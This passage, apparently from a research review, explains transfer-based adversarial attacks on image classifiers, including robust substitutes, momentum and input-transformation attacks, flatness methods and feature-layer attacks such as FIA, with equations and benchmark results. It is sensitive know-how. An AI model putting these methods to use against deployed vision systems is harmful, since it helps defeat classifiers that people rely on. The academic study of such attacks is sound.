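Popular training methods that improve accuracy on new images can make a substitute worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained ResNet18 substitutes on CIFAR-10 and used them to attack a ResNet50 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Attacks from an ordinary substitute succeeded 79.9% of the time. Heavy use of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, reduced this to 31.3%. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced it to 19.5%.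 Both methods changed the direction of the substitute's gradients, which then aligned less closely with the target's.

### Slightly robust substitutes

Adversarial training is meant to protect a model, but a small amount of it can make the model a better substitute. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, took public ResNet50 models that had trained against perturbations of different Euclidean lengths. They used each one to make targeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet images, raising the logit of the target class for 300 steps within a budget of 16/255:

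| Length of perturbations in the substitute's training | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,000 numbers in an image, alters each by less than a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Yet training the substitute at this length nearly doubled the success rate on VGG16 and multiplied it by more than eight on the vision transformer. Attacks on convolutional targets worked best with a substitute trained at about 0.1, while attacks on transformers worked best with a somewhat more robust one. Beyond these levels, success fell.

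The gain from using a slightly robust substitute is also large compared with that from changing the objective. Springer and colleagues list published results for the Feature Distribution Attack, which works on intermediate features. With an ordinary substitute, it reached 43.5% on VGG16 and 57.9% on DenseNet121. Their own output attack reached 40.0% and 77.9% with an ordinary substitute, and 78.8% and 84.0% with the slightly robust one. The comparison is rough because they took the feature-layer figures from the original paper instead of repeating the experiment. Still, researchers who give their feature-layer attack a better substitute than their decision-layer attack could easily mistake the effect of the substitute for that of the layer.

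*Defense That Attacks* tested robust substitutes more widely. It compared adversarially trained and ordinary versions of both its four substitutes and its eight targets. The attack averaged the substitute's gradients over darkened copies of each image. The average accuracy that remained was:

| Substitutes | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
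| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust substitutes were better in both columns. Their advantage was only about six percentage points against ordinary targets, less than the spread between architectures, but much larger against robust targets. The ordinary EfficientNet-B0, at 22.8%, did better than three of the four robust substitutes. Robust training also weakened the attack when the substitute and target were closely related. DenseNet201 kept 8.45% accuracy when the attacker used an ordinary DenseNet121, but 11.95% with the robust version. The EfficientNet and vision-transformer pairs showed the same pattern.

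The researchers trained the benchmark's robust models against changes of only 2/255, so the results do not show how well strongly robust substitutes would work. The ordinary models were ready-made, while the researchers trained the robust ones themselves, using no extra data augmentation for the convolutional networks. Some augmentation badly hurts transfer, so part of the robust models' advantage may come from other differences in training.

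### Do robust substitutes follow shared features?

Springer et al. and *Defense That Attacks* both attribute the improvement to shared features. On this account, training against small perturbations makes a network rely less on its own peculiar patterns and more on patterns that other networks also use. Too much robustness makes the network ignore fragile patterns that ordinary targets still depend on, so transfer falls again.

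Springer and colleagues tested this by altering an image until its features in the substitute's next-to-last layer resembled those of a second image. They then measured how similar the two images' features were in other networks. Over 9,900 pairs, the average cosine similarity in VGG16 was 0.333 with an ordinary substitute, 0.528 with one trained at 0.1, and 0.333 again at 5. In the vision transformer, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206, then fell to 0.086. The features transferred best at roughly the same levels of robustness as the labels did.

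*Defense That Attacks* includes images showing which pixels most influence each network. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the explanation, but a few images cannot establish that the same features caused the transfer.

Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients directly and found something that seems to contradict it. As they increased the strength of adversarial training, the substitute's gradients on ordinary images became steadily less similar to those of ordinary targets. They attribute the benefit of slight robustness to smoothness instead. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about

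g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes as the image moves. When H is large, the gradient soon points somewhere else, and an attack can end up following bumps in the loss that only the substitute has. Adversarial training penalises the rise in loss near each training image and so flattens these bumps. In the experiments, most of the smoothing came with the first small amount of robustness, while the loss of gradient similarity continued. Transfer could therefore rise at first and then fall.

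Smoothness alone is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues also penalised the size of the input gradient during training, which produced some of the smoothest substitutes. On CIFAR-10, these usually transferred less well than substitutes trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding network weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the order was reversed. Combining sharpness-aware minimisation with a penalty on the gradients of the logits worked better than either alone in most tests. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the combination reached 83.1%, compared with 59.0% for adversarial training and 54.3% for ordinary training.

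Both findings can be true because they concern different stages of the attack. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients at the unaltered image, whereas Springer and colleagues looked at the features after 300 steps. A robust substitute might start in a slightly worse direction but follow it more consistently, and so change features that the target also uses. That would also explain why ordinary substitutes do better against closely related models, whose gradients already resemble their own. But Springer and colleagues' test cannot separate the effect of shared features from that of smoothness, since a smoother substitute could make any perturbation transfer better, including one that copies features. The evidence that robust gradients follow shared features is stronger when the target is also robust. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarially trained models and models with penalised input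 gradients have gradients that agree closely with one another, which fits the 13.2% accuracy that robust targets kept against robust substitutes.

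## How do attacks on the output decision work, and why do they overfit the substitute?

Once an attacker has a substitute model, the most direct approach is to raise its classification loss. The basic multi-step version of this attack fools the substitute almost every time but often fails on other models. Most later improvements to decision-layer attacks are meant to make them succeed more often on those other models.

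### The gradient at the logits

Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. The first term adds −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. The gradient at the logits is therefore

∂L/∂z = p − Y,

where Y is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

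In a three-class example from *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022), logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2 become probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. If the first class is the true one, the loss gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07). The attack therefore lowers the true class's logit and raises the other two, mainly that of the second most likely class.

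Backpropagation carries this gradient down to the pixels. By the chain rule,

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (pᵢ − Yᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ = Σ pᵢ (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y), with the last sum over the wrong classes only.

Each term in the last sum is a direction that raises the score of one wrong class relative to the true class, weighted by the substitute's current probability for that wrong class. So the attack mainly raises the score of the wrong class that is most probable under the substitute, even if the target ranks the classes differently.

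Other output losses change these weights. One common choice is the margin loss zⱼ − z_y, where j is the highest-scoring wrong class. Its gradient in the example is (−1, 1, 0), which points directly toward the nearest boundary. Zhang, Benz and colleagues propose a relative cross-entropy that weights all wrong classes equally, with a gradient of (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33).

In their untargeted tests from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the choice of loss hardly affected the success rate, which was 76.5% for the margin loss, 75.4% for cross-entropy and 75.8% for relative cross-entropy. But it did affect how far the true class fell in the target model's ranking of 1,000 classes. Its average rank was 15 with the margin loss, 34 with cross-entropy and 72 with relative cross-entropy. The choice of loss matters much more for targeted attacks.

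### One step, many steps and momentum

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole perturbation budget in one step along the sign of the gradient. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a long step soon stops matching the gradient's direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report that FGSM made an ImageNet classifier err on about 63% to 69% of images at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, so making the budget sixteen times as large barely increased the error rate.

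The iterative version (I-FGSM) recomputes the gradient after each small step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))), starting from x₀ = x.

Here L(xₜ) is the loss at the current image, α is the step size, and clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. A common choice is α = ε/T for T steps, so ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to 16/255.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, computes

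gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by it keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The number μ sets how much earlier gradients count. The method reduces to I-FGSM at μ = 0 and adds up all the normalised gradients so far at μ = 1, the value that transferred best.

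Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 2 and −1 over four steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down again, so it ends where it began. MI-FGSM uses the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 3. These are all positive, so it moves the value up all four times.

Wang and colleagues tested all three methods with ResNet-50 as the substitute:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
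|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

Going from one step (FGSM) to ten (I-FGSM) doubles the success rate on the substitute, ResNet-50, but cuts it by a third on VGG-16. Adding momentum (MI-FGSM) raises the VGG-16 rate to slightly above that of FGSM. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM differ by only 0.3 percentage points on ResNet-50 but by 21.4 on VGG-16, so success on the substitute does not reliably predict transfer. FGSM fools VGG-16 more often than it fools ResNet-50, probably because VGG-16 is easier to disturb in general.

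### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare crafting an adversarial example to training a model, with the attacker optimizing the pixels on the substitute and the target serving as new data. The perturbation can exploit quirks of the substitute, much as a classifier can fit quirks of its training set.

Two networks may have similar decision boundaries overall, but each also has small, irregular regions of its own where the label changes. FGSM computes only one gradient, at the original image, so it cannot adjust to these regions. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at each step and moves in the direction that increases the loss fastest, which can lead it into a region that exists only in the substitute. The loss there is already high, so the attack tends to stay.

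Dong and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive perturbations also pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) proposes that gradient directions near the original image transfer better than those found further away. An attack that took smaller steps as it went on, to give the early directions more weight, still transferred worse than FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the original image.

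Some of the early evidence for overfitting depends on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network, a convolutional classifier, and tested them on a second Inception v3 trained from different random weights. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first network, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for the iterative attack. When they counted all images, the second network's error rates were nearly the same, at 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack.

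The gap in the first count may be partly a selection effect. FGSM fooled the first copy on 65% of images, compared with 78% for the iterative attack, and the images FGSM succeeded on were presumably the easiest to get wrong on any model. But there was also a gap on a stricter test, where FGSM pushed the true class out of the second copy's top five answers on 28% of all images and the iterative attack on 17%. Kurakin and colleagues offered overfitting as one possible explanation and did not study it further.

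Zhang, Benz and colleagues found a second cause. I-FGSM often leaves much of its perturbation budget unused. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full 16/255. I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel value reaches that limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If the directions were random, the typical change would be about 5/255.

To separate the effects, they held the step size fixed and increased the number of steps. Transfer improved, and with enough steps I-FGSM overtook FGSM. The transfer rate rose and fell with the Euclidean length of the perturbation. But length cannot be the only factor, because no perturbation within the budget is longer than FGSM's, and I-FGSM still transferred better.

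This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found that more steps hurt I-FGSM. But they made the steps smaller as they added more of them, so an indecisive pixel also moved less in total. They also acknowledge that momentum lengthens the perturbation, as in the one-pixel example above, and that this may help transfer. The gain from momentum may therefore come at least partly from the longer perturbation, rather than from avoiding regions peculiar to the substitute.

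The step schedule can make a large difference to a baseline attack's success rate. In tests by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, plain I-FGSM on ResNet50 with 20 steps of 4/255 fooled a version of VGG16 76.4% of the time, compared with 36.5% for VGG-16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the schedule may not explain the whole gap. But when a feature-layer attack beats ten-step I-FGSM, the I-FGSM attack may not have used all the perturbation it was allowed.

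### Averaging gradients over altered images

Training on cropped, shifted or resized photographs helps a classifier avoid overfitting. An attacker can do something similar by computing the gradient on several altered copies of the current image:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(Tᵢ(x′)), y).

Each Tᵢ is a random alteration, such as a change of size. Backpropagation passes through the alteration as well, so every gradient is taken with respect to the original pixels. If a pattern fools the substitute only at one exact position and scale, its contributions to the gradient differ from copy to copy and largely cancel when averaged. The contributions of a pattern that works in most copies remain. The method is based on the assumption that a perturbation that still works after the image is altered will also work on a different model.

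The benchmark includes many such transformations, all combined with momentum. Three of them show how much the choice matters:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| With random resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| With translation (TIM) | 97.8% | 57.9% | 15.3% |
| With block shuffling and rotation (BSR) | 99.0% | 96.8% | 54.3% |

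TIM avoids computing a gradient for each shifted image and moving it back into place before averaging. If slightly shifted images have about the same gradient, the average is a blurred copy of a single gradient, W ∗ ∇ₓL, where W is a smoothing kernel. Blurring takes almost no extra computation and removes pixel-level detail. TIM gave no improvement on VGG-16, although it helped against several defended models.

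BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. Networks differ in which parts of an object they use most, and moving the parts makes it harder for the attack to depend on those the substitute uses most. On the vision transformer, the result is 54.3% against 14.5%, a far larger gain than momentum gave.

Another transformation, DeCoWA, warps the image elastically. It fooled the substitute, ResNet-50, on 92.6% of images and the target, VGG-16, on 98.7%. This is what we would expect if overfitting were the problem, since the attack loses a little success on the substitute and gains much more on the target.

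### Seeking flat regions of the loss

Research on training also suggests that a classifier generalises better when small changes to its weights barely change its loss. The equivalent for an attack is an adversarial image for which nearby images also have a high loss.

To see why this should help, suppose the target's loss surface looks like the substitute's but is slightly displaced. At the top of a narrow peak, the substitute's loss is 8, but the target's is only 2. On a broad hill, the substitute's loss is 6 and the target's is 5. An attacker who simply maximises the substitute's loss will choose the peak and do worse on the target. The smoother substitutes in the previous section have fewer such peaks, whereas here the attacker keeps an ordinary substitute and searches for its broad hills.

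Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, do this by penalising steep slopes. Their attack, Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN), has the objective

maximise L(x′) − λ · max ‖∇ₓL(x″)‖₂,

where the inner maximum is over all points x″ within a distance ζ of x′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the steepest nearby slope is impractical, so PGN samples points at random. It also avoids computing second derivatives, which the penalty would normally require. At each sampled point it computes the gradient g₁, takes a short step of length α downhill, and computes the gradient g₂ there. The penalty's own gradient is approximately (g₁ − g₂)/α, so the attack follows

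g₁ − λ(g₁ − g₂)/α = (1 − δ) g₁ + δ g₂, with δ = λ/α.

An equal mixture of the two gradients, δ = 0.5, transferred best.

Ge and colleagues tested the penalty alone by adding it to I-FGSM on Inception v3. The success rate on Inception v4, a later network in the same family, rose from 27.8% to 37.9%, and the attack took just under twice as long. Using exact second derivatives gave 39.2% but took nine times as long as plain I-FGSM.

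The full method reaches 90.6% on Inception v4, compared with 51.0% for MI-FGSM, but it requires much more computation. Each step averages over 20 random points and computes two gradients for each. The points are drawn from a neighbourhood that extends 48/255 in every direction, three times the perturbation budget.

Much of the gain probably comes from this averaging. VMI-FGSM, an earlier attack that averages over 20 nearby points without penalising slopes, reached 74.8% in the same test. The penalty and PGN's wider neighbourhood would then account for roughly 16 of the 40 points PGN gained over MI-FGSM.

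Sampling random neighbours is itself a kind of input transformation because it adds noise to the image, which may be why the two remedies overlap. Adding random resizing to PGN raised its success rate on Inception v4 only from 90.6% to 93.6%, but raised it from 45.3% to 59.8% against one adversarially trained network.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory connecting flatness with transfer. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, supply one for a simple measure of flatness:

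R(x′) = average of |L(x″) − L(x′)| over points x″ within ξ of x′.

A small R means the loss hardly changes nearby. They prove that improving this kind of flatness reduces the discrepancy between models. The attack has to find a region where the loss is high as well as flat, because an unaltered photograph that the substitute classifies confidently may also lie in a flat region, where the loss is low.

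Qiu and colleagues also used 100 images to compare two types of earlier flatness attack. Worst-case attacks guard against the worst point nearby, while average-case attacks improve the average over the neighbourhood. After success had levelled off, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.10 to 0.25 in the worst-case attacks and 0.38 to 0.88 in the average-case ones. Qiu and colleagues conclude that worst-case attacks keep jumping between sensitive points, while average-case attacks settle too early on a mediocre plateau.

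Their attack, MEF, combines the two approaches. It searches close to the current image for the neighbourhood with the worst average, then improves that neighbourhood. By reusing gradients, it beat PGN's success rate by 4% on average with half the computation, and by 8% with the same amount. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF fooled VGG-16 on 95.3% of images and the vision transformer on 68.4%, compared with 88.7% and 50.1% for PGN.

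### The substitute's last layers

All these attacks still begin at the substitute's logits. Written out layer by layer, the gradient is

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ Wᵀ (p − Y).

Here Jₗ describes how the output of layer l responds to its input at the current image, and W now denotes the weights that turn the last feature list into logits. The product Wᵀ(p − Y) is a weighted sum of the differences between each wrong class's output weights and the true class's. The same kind of differences determine the best perturbation in the toy superposition network.

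Transformations and flatness methods average this gradient over many altered or nearby images. Averaging weakens whatever varies from image to image, including much of the detail in the Jₗ and p. But the substitute's output weights W are the same for every image. If they rely heavily on a feature that the target ignores, every gradient in the average has the same bias, and taking more samples won't remove it.

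Attacking several substitutes averages over different output weights, and the success rate depends on how the attacker combines the models. Dong and colleagues attacked three substitutes with momentum and tested the results on Inception v3, which they had left out of the ensemble. The attack succeeded 87.9% of the time when they averaged the models' logits, 83.3% when they averaged probabilities and 81.9% when they averaged losses. The gradient formula suggests a possible reason, which is that averaging logits gives a single p − Y, so the gradients through all the substitutes favour the same wrong classes. When losses are averaged, each substitute has its own p − Y, which favours the wrong classes with the highest probability under that substitute.

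A feature-layer attack avoids W, but its gradient still passes through the lower layers, whose weights are also the same for every image. It also has to find a useful direction without the class information that the last layers provide.

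## How do attacks on intermediate features work?

Attacks on the output aim to make the true class less probable. A middle layer produces thousands of numbers that are not class scores, so an attacker who works there must first decide which changes to those numbers count as damage. Feature-layer attacks differ mainly in their criterion for damage.

Suppose a layer of the substitute computes four features for an image, h = (3, 1, 0.5, 2), and the attacker can either lower the first feature by 1 or raise the third by 1. Real attackers cannot change one feature at a time, because they change pixels and each pixel affects many features. But the objective of any feature-layer attack still scores one of these two changes higher than the other.

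### Moving the features as far as possible

The simplest rule is that all changes count equally. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, solve

maximise ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the feature map of one middle layer of VGG-16. In the four-feature example, both changes move the features a distance of 1, so they score the same.

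Naseer and colleagues chose this objective after studying how output attacks change features. As I-FGSM took more steps on Inception v3, the distance between the original and altered features shrank, and transfer to Inception v4 also fell. With momentum, the distance stayed high. They concluded that an attacker should maximise the distance directly. However, as in the tests by Dong and colleagues, the step size decreased as the number of steps grew, so the features may have moved less because the perturbation was smaller.

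At the unaltered image the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. The attack therefore begins by adding random noise. After that, it follows the gradient of the distance, which is proportional to

Jᵀ(h(x′) − h(x)),

where the matrix J describes how the layer's features respond to small changes in the pixels. If the layers below were exactly linear, a perturbation δ would move the features by Jδ, and the gradient would be proportional to JᵀJδ. Multiplying by JᵀJ again and again turns almost any starting noise into the pattern that the lower layers amplify most. The real layers are not linear and the real attack uses only the gradient's sign, so this is a rough picture. But it shows what plain distance measures, which is the sensitivity of the lower layers. The layers above play no part, so the attack may spend its budget on a change that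 they barely react to.

The attack needs no labels or classification loss, so Naseer and colleagues could also use it against object detectors and segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Distorting several layers at once did not help noticeably. They also found that Inception and ResNet substitutes did not allow enough distortion within the budget, so the method depends on a suitable substitute.

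*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) presents dSVA, an attack that does without the classifier's features too. It trains a network to generate perturbations that disturb the features of vision transformers trained without labels. According to Wang and colleagues, these features come from DINO, which captures the overall structure of an image, and MAE, which captures local texture.

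Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, keep the output loss and add feature distance to it. Their attack, TAP, solves

maximise L(f(x′), y) + λ Σₗ ‖T(hₗ(x′)) − T(hₗ(x))‖₂ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x′ − x)|.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second adds up the feature distances over many layers. T rescales a layer's features to lie between 0 and 1, then takes the square root of each feature's size and keeps its sign. The square root stops the largest features from dominating, so raising a feature from 0 to 0.01 counts as much as raising one from 0.81 to 1. In the third term, R averages the perturbation over each 3 × 3 block of pixels. If neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, the average is close to zero, so this term favours smooth perturbations that later convolutions will not average away.

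Zhou and colleagues added the feature term because the gradient of the output loss becomes extremely small as it passes back through a deep network. This can't fully explain any improvement, since TAP uses only the sign of the gradient, and shrinking a gradient uniformly doesn't change its signs. The feature term must also change the direction of the perturbation. On its own, the smoothness term made the attack more effective against several adversarially trained models but slightly less effective against two ordinary ones.

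Naseer and colleagues object that TAP needs labels. The TAP experiments used the substitute's prediction as the label, so nobody has to label the images, but the substitute must be a classifier.

### Separating helpful features from harmful ones

Maximising plain distance does not distinguish changes that help the true class from changes that hurt it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* that some features in a middle layer support the correct answer and others count against it. An attacker should weaken the first group and strengthen the second, but maximising distance can just as easily weaken both.

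The Feature Disruptive Attack was an early attempt to distinguish the two groups of attacks. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) first examined how much of the original image survives in the features after an ordinary output attack. They used feature inversion, which searches for an image that would produce a given set of features. The inversion of the attacked image closely resembled that of the original, even though the predicted label had changed.

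Their attack assumes that a feature supports the current label if it is larger than average. At each location in the image, they compute the mean C over all the channels (the separate grids that make up a feature map) and then solve

maximise Σₗ [ log ‖features of x′ that were below C‖₂ − log ‖features of x′ that were above C‖₂ ],

with one term for each layer. The groups come from the original image and stay fixed while the features change. The first part of each term grows as the weak features get stronger, and the second shrinks as the strong ones get weaker.

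If the four numbers in the example are four channels at one location, their mean is 1.625. The Feature Disruptive Attack is designed to lower the features above the mean, 3 and 2, and raise those below it, 1 and 0.5. Lowering the first feature by 1 improves the objective by 0.24, while raising the third by 1 improves it by 0.48. Raising the third feature helps more because the weak group starts smaller and so grows by a larger proportion.

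Ganeshan and colleagues compared the Feature Disruptive Attack with three output attacks at a budget of 8/255. Just before the final layer of ResNet-152, the average cosine distance between the original and altered features was 0.81 for the Feature Disruptive Attack and 0.37 to 0.60 for the output attacks. On Inception v3 the gap was much smaller, at 0.55 against 0.41 to 0.51. These distances were measured in the attacked network itself, so they don't show whether the greater damage transfers to other models.

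The rule for sorting features is the weak point. Ganeshan and colleagues found it usable in practice but acknowledge that not every large feature supports the current label. A strong response to the sky behind a bird, for instance, may have little to do with the label "bird". The rule also gives each feature only a direction, up or down, and doesn't measure how much the feature matters to the classifier.

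### Extending an earlier attack

An ordinary attack on the output already shows which way the features should move. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, use it as a guide. They first run an attack such as I-FGSM to get an adversarial image x* and record how it moved the features of a chosen layer:

v = h(x*) − h(x).

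Then they look for a new image x′ that solves

maximise v · (h(x′) − h(x)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

This dot product is the projection of the new feature change onto the old one, multiplied by the constant length of v. It grows when the features move further or more closely in the direction of v, so the attacker can accept a less accurate direction to get a larger change.

Huang and colleagues argue that this trade is possible inside the network but not in the pixels. The budget limits how far the pixels can move, and larger pixel changes are more visible. The budget does not directly limit how far the features can move. Two perturbations with the same budget can move the features by very different amounts, so the second attack can often move them further without changing the image more.

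Suppose the first attack changes the four features to (2.2, 1.3, 0.6, 1.5), so v = (−0.8, 0.3, 0.1, −0.5). Lowering the first feature by 1 scores 0.8, and raising the third by 1 scores 0.1. Unlike the previous two objectives, this one gives a much higher score for lowering the first feature than for raising the third.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version that scores the size and direction of the feature change separately:

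maximise α · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖v‖ + cos(h(x′) − h(x), v).

This could transfer better than the plain projection, but the best α differed from model to model and took a lot of tuning.

The guide comes from an attack that overfits the substitute, so running that attack for longer may make the guide worse. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Plain I-FGSM transferred better with more steps. But when they used its result as a guide, transfer peaked at about ten I-FGSM steps and then got worse.

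They also proposed using every step of the first attack instead of only the last. If hₜ is the feature map after step t and Lₜ is the loss there, they fit weights u so that u · (hₜ − h₀) approximates Lₜ, with a penalty on large weights. The second attack then maximises u · (h(x′) − h(x)). With only one step to fit, this is the same as the attack of Huang and colleagues.

Fitting the regression made little difference. When the penalty is extremely strong, the direction of u is the sum of the feature changes, each multiplied by its loss. That sum gave an average success rate of 79.38%, compared with 79.55% for the best penalty. Any benefit from using all the steps seems to come almost entirely from combining several directions.

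### The Feature Importance-aware Attack, line by line

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, get their direction from the classifier's gradients instead. A feature is important, on their account, if changing it a little would change the true class's logit a lot. Their attack, FIA, is the basis of most of the later methods. It works as follows:

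1. Make a copy of the original image and set each pixel to zero with probability p_d.
2. Run this copy through the substitute and compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the features at layer k. This gives one number per feature.
3. Repeat the first two steps N times with different random pixels, add up the gradients and divide the total by its length. The result is a list of weights, w.
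4. Define the objective as the weighted sum of the features, S(x′) = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ(x′).
5. Starting from the original image, lower this sum with T steps of MI-FGSM, moving against the accumulated gradient instead of along it.

The attack lowers features with positive weights, which support the true class, and raises features with negative weights, which count against it.

The first step drops random pixels, which is meant to separate features of the object from quirks of the substitute. Dropping some pixels changes an image's fine details but preserves its overall shapes and much of its texture. Suppose one feature responds to a bird's head and another to noise in the background, and both have a gradient of 0.9 in the original image. Over three altered copies, the first might have gradients of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and the second 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The averages are 0.8 and 0, so only the first feature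 keeps a large weight.

Some output attacks in the previous section also average gradients over altered images, but they do so at every step. FIA averages once, before the attack starts, and then keeps the weights fixed. Each of its T steps runs only the part of the network up to layer k, so it takes less computation than a step of an output attack.

Dividing by the length in the third step does not change the attack. It scales all the weights by the same positive number, which scales the gradient by that number too, and MI-FGSM removes this factor when it rescales each gradient.

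Now suppose the four features (3, 1, 0.5, 2) have weights (0.8, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5). The weighted sum is

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.25.

Lowering the first feature by 1 reduces the sum to 2.45, which is progress for the attacker. Raising the third by 1 increases it to 3.35, which slightly helps the true class. The four objectives therefore score the same two changes quite differently:

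| Objective | Lower the first feature by 1 | Raise the third feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | +1 | +1 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | +0.24 | +0.48 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| FIA | +0.8 | −0.1 |

A positive number means progress towards the objective. The rows use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a row. The change that most advances the Feature Disruptive Attack's objective is the only one that works against FIA's, because the third feature is small but supports the true class.

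Wang, Guo and colleagues support their explanation with pictures of gradients in a middle layer of VGG16. The averaged gradients lie mostly on the object, while the gradients from the original image are noisy and spread over the background. This shows that averaging removes noise, but not that other networks rely on the remaining features, as transfer requires.

### FIA is an approximate attack on the output

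FIA's objective contains only features, but the weights on those features come from a logit. A short derivation shows that FIA is closely related to an attack on the output, although it is usually classed as a feature-layer attack.

Call the part of the substitute above layer k G, so that the true class's logit is z_y = G(h). When the features change from h to h′, the logit becomes approximately

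G(h′) ≈ G(h) + ∇G(h) · (h′ − h).

This replaces the upper layers with a linear function that matches them at the original image. Now use FIA's averaged weights w in place of the gradient ∇G(h). The approximate logit of the altered image is

ẑ_y(x′) = G(h(x)) + w · (h(x′) − h(x)) = w · h(x′) + constant.

The constant depends only on the original image, so the attacker cannot change it. FIA minimises w · h(x′), which is therefore the same as minimising ẑ_y, the logit of the true class when one fixed linear function replaces all the layers above k.

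The gradients with respect to the pixels show how the two attacks differ:

attack on the true logit: J(x′)ᵀ ∇G(h(x′))

FIA: J(x′)ᵀ w

The logit attack and FIA both backpropagate gradients through the same lower layers. The logit attack recomputes the upper part of the gradient at every step, while FIA reuses an average it computed at the start. Without FIA's pixel dropping, the first steps of the two attacks would be identical.

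The two kinds of attack therefore lie on a continuum, and the choice of layer k determines where FIA falls on it. If k is the logit layer, there are no layers above it for the linear function to replace. The weights are then 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and FIA is exactly an attack on the true class's logit. As k moves down, the linear function replaces more of the network.

The Intermediate Level Attack also belongs on this continuum. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that its guide v is approximately a multiple of the loss gradient at the original features. Maximising the projection onto v would then be the same as raising a linear approximation of the loss. The argument assumes that the first attack moved the features along that gradient. Allowed pixel changes may not be able to produce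 exactly that movement, so v is probably a rougher approximation than FIA's weights. Plain distance is outside this continuum because it does not approximate the upper layers.

FIA therefore still depends on the substitute's output weights for the true class, which the attacker uses to compute w. But unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't emphasize particular wrong classes, so it doesn't depend on which wrong class has the highest probability under the substitute.

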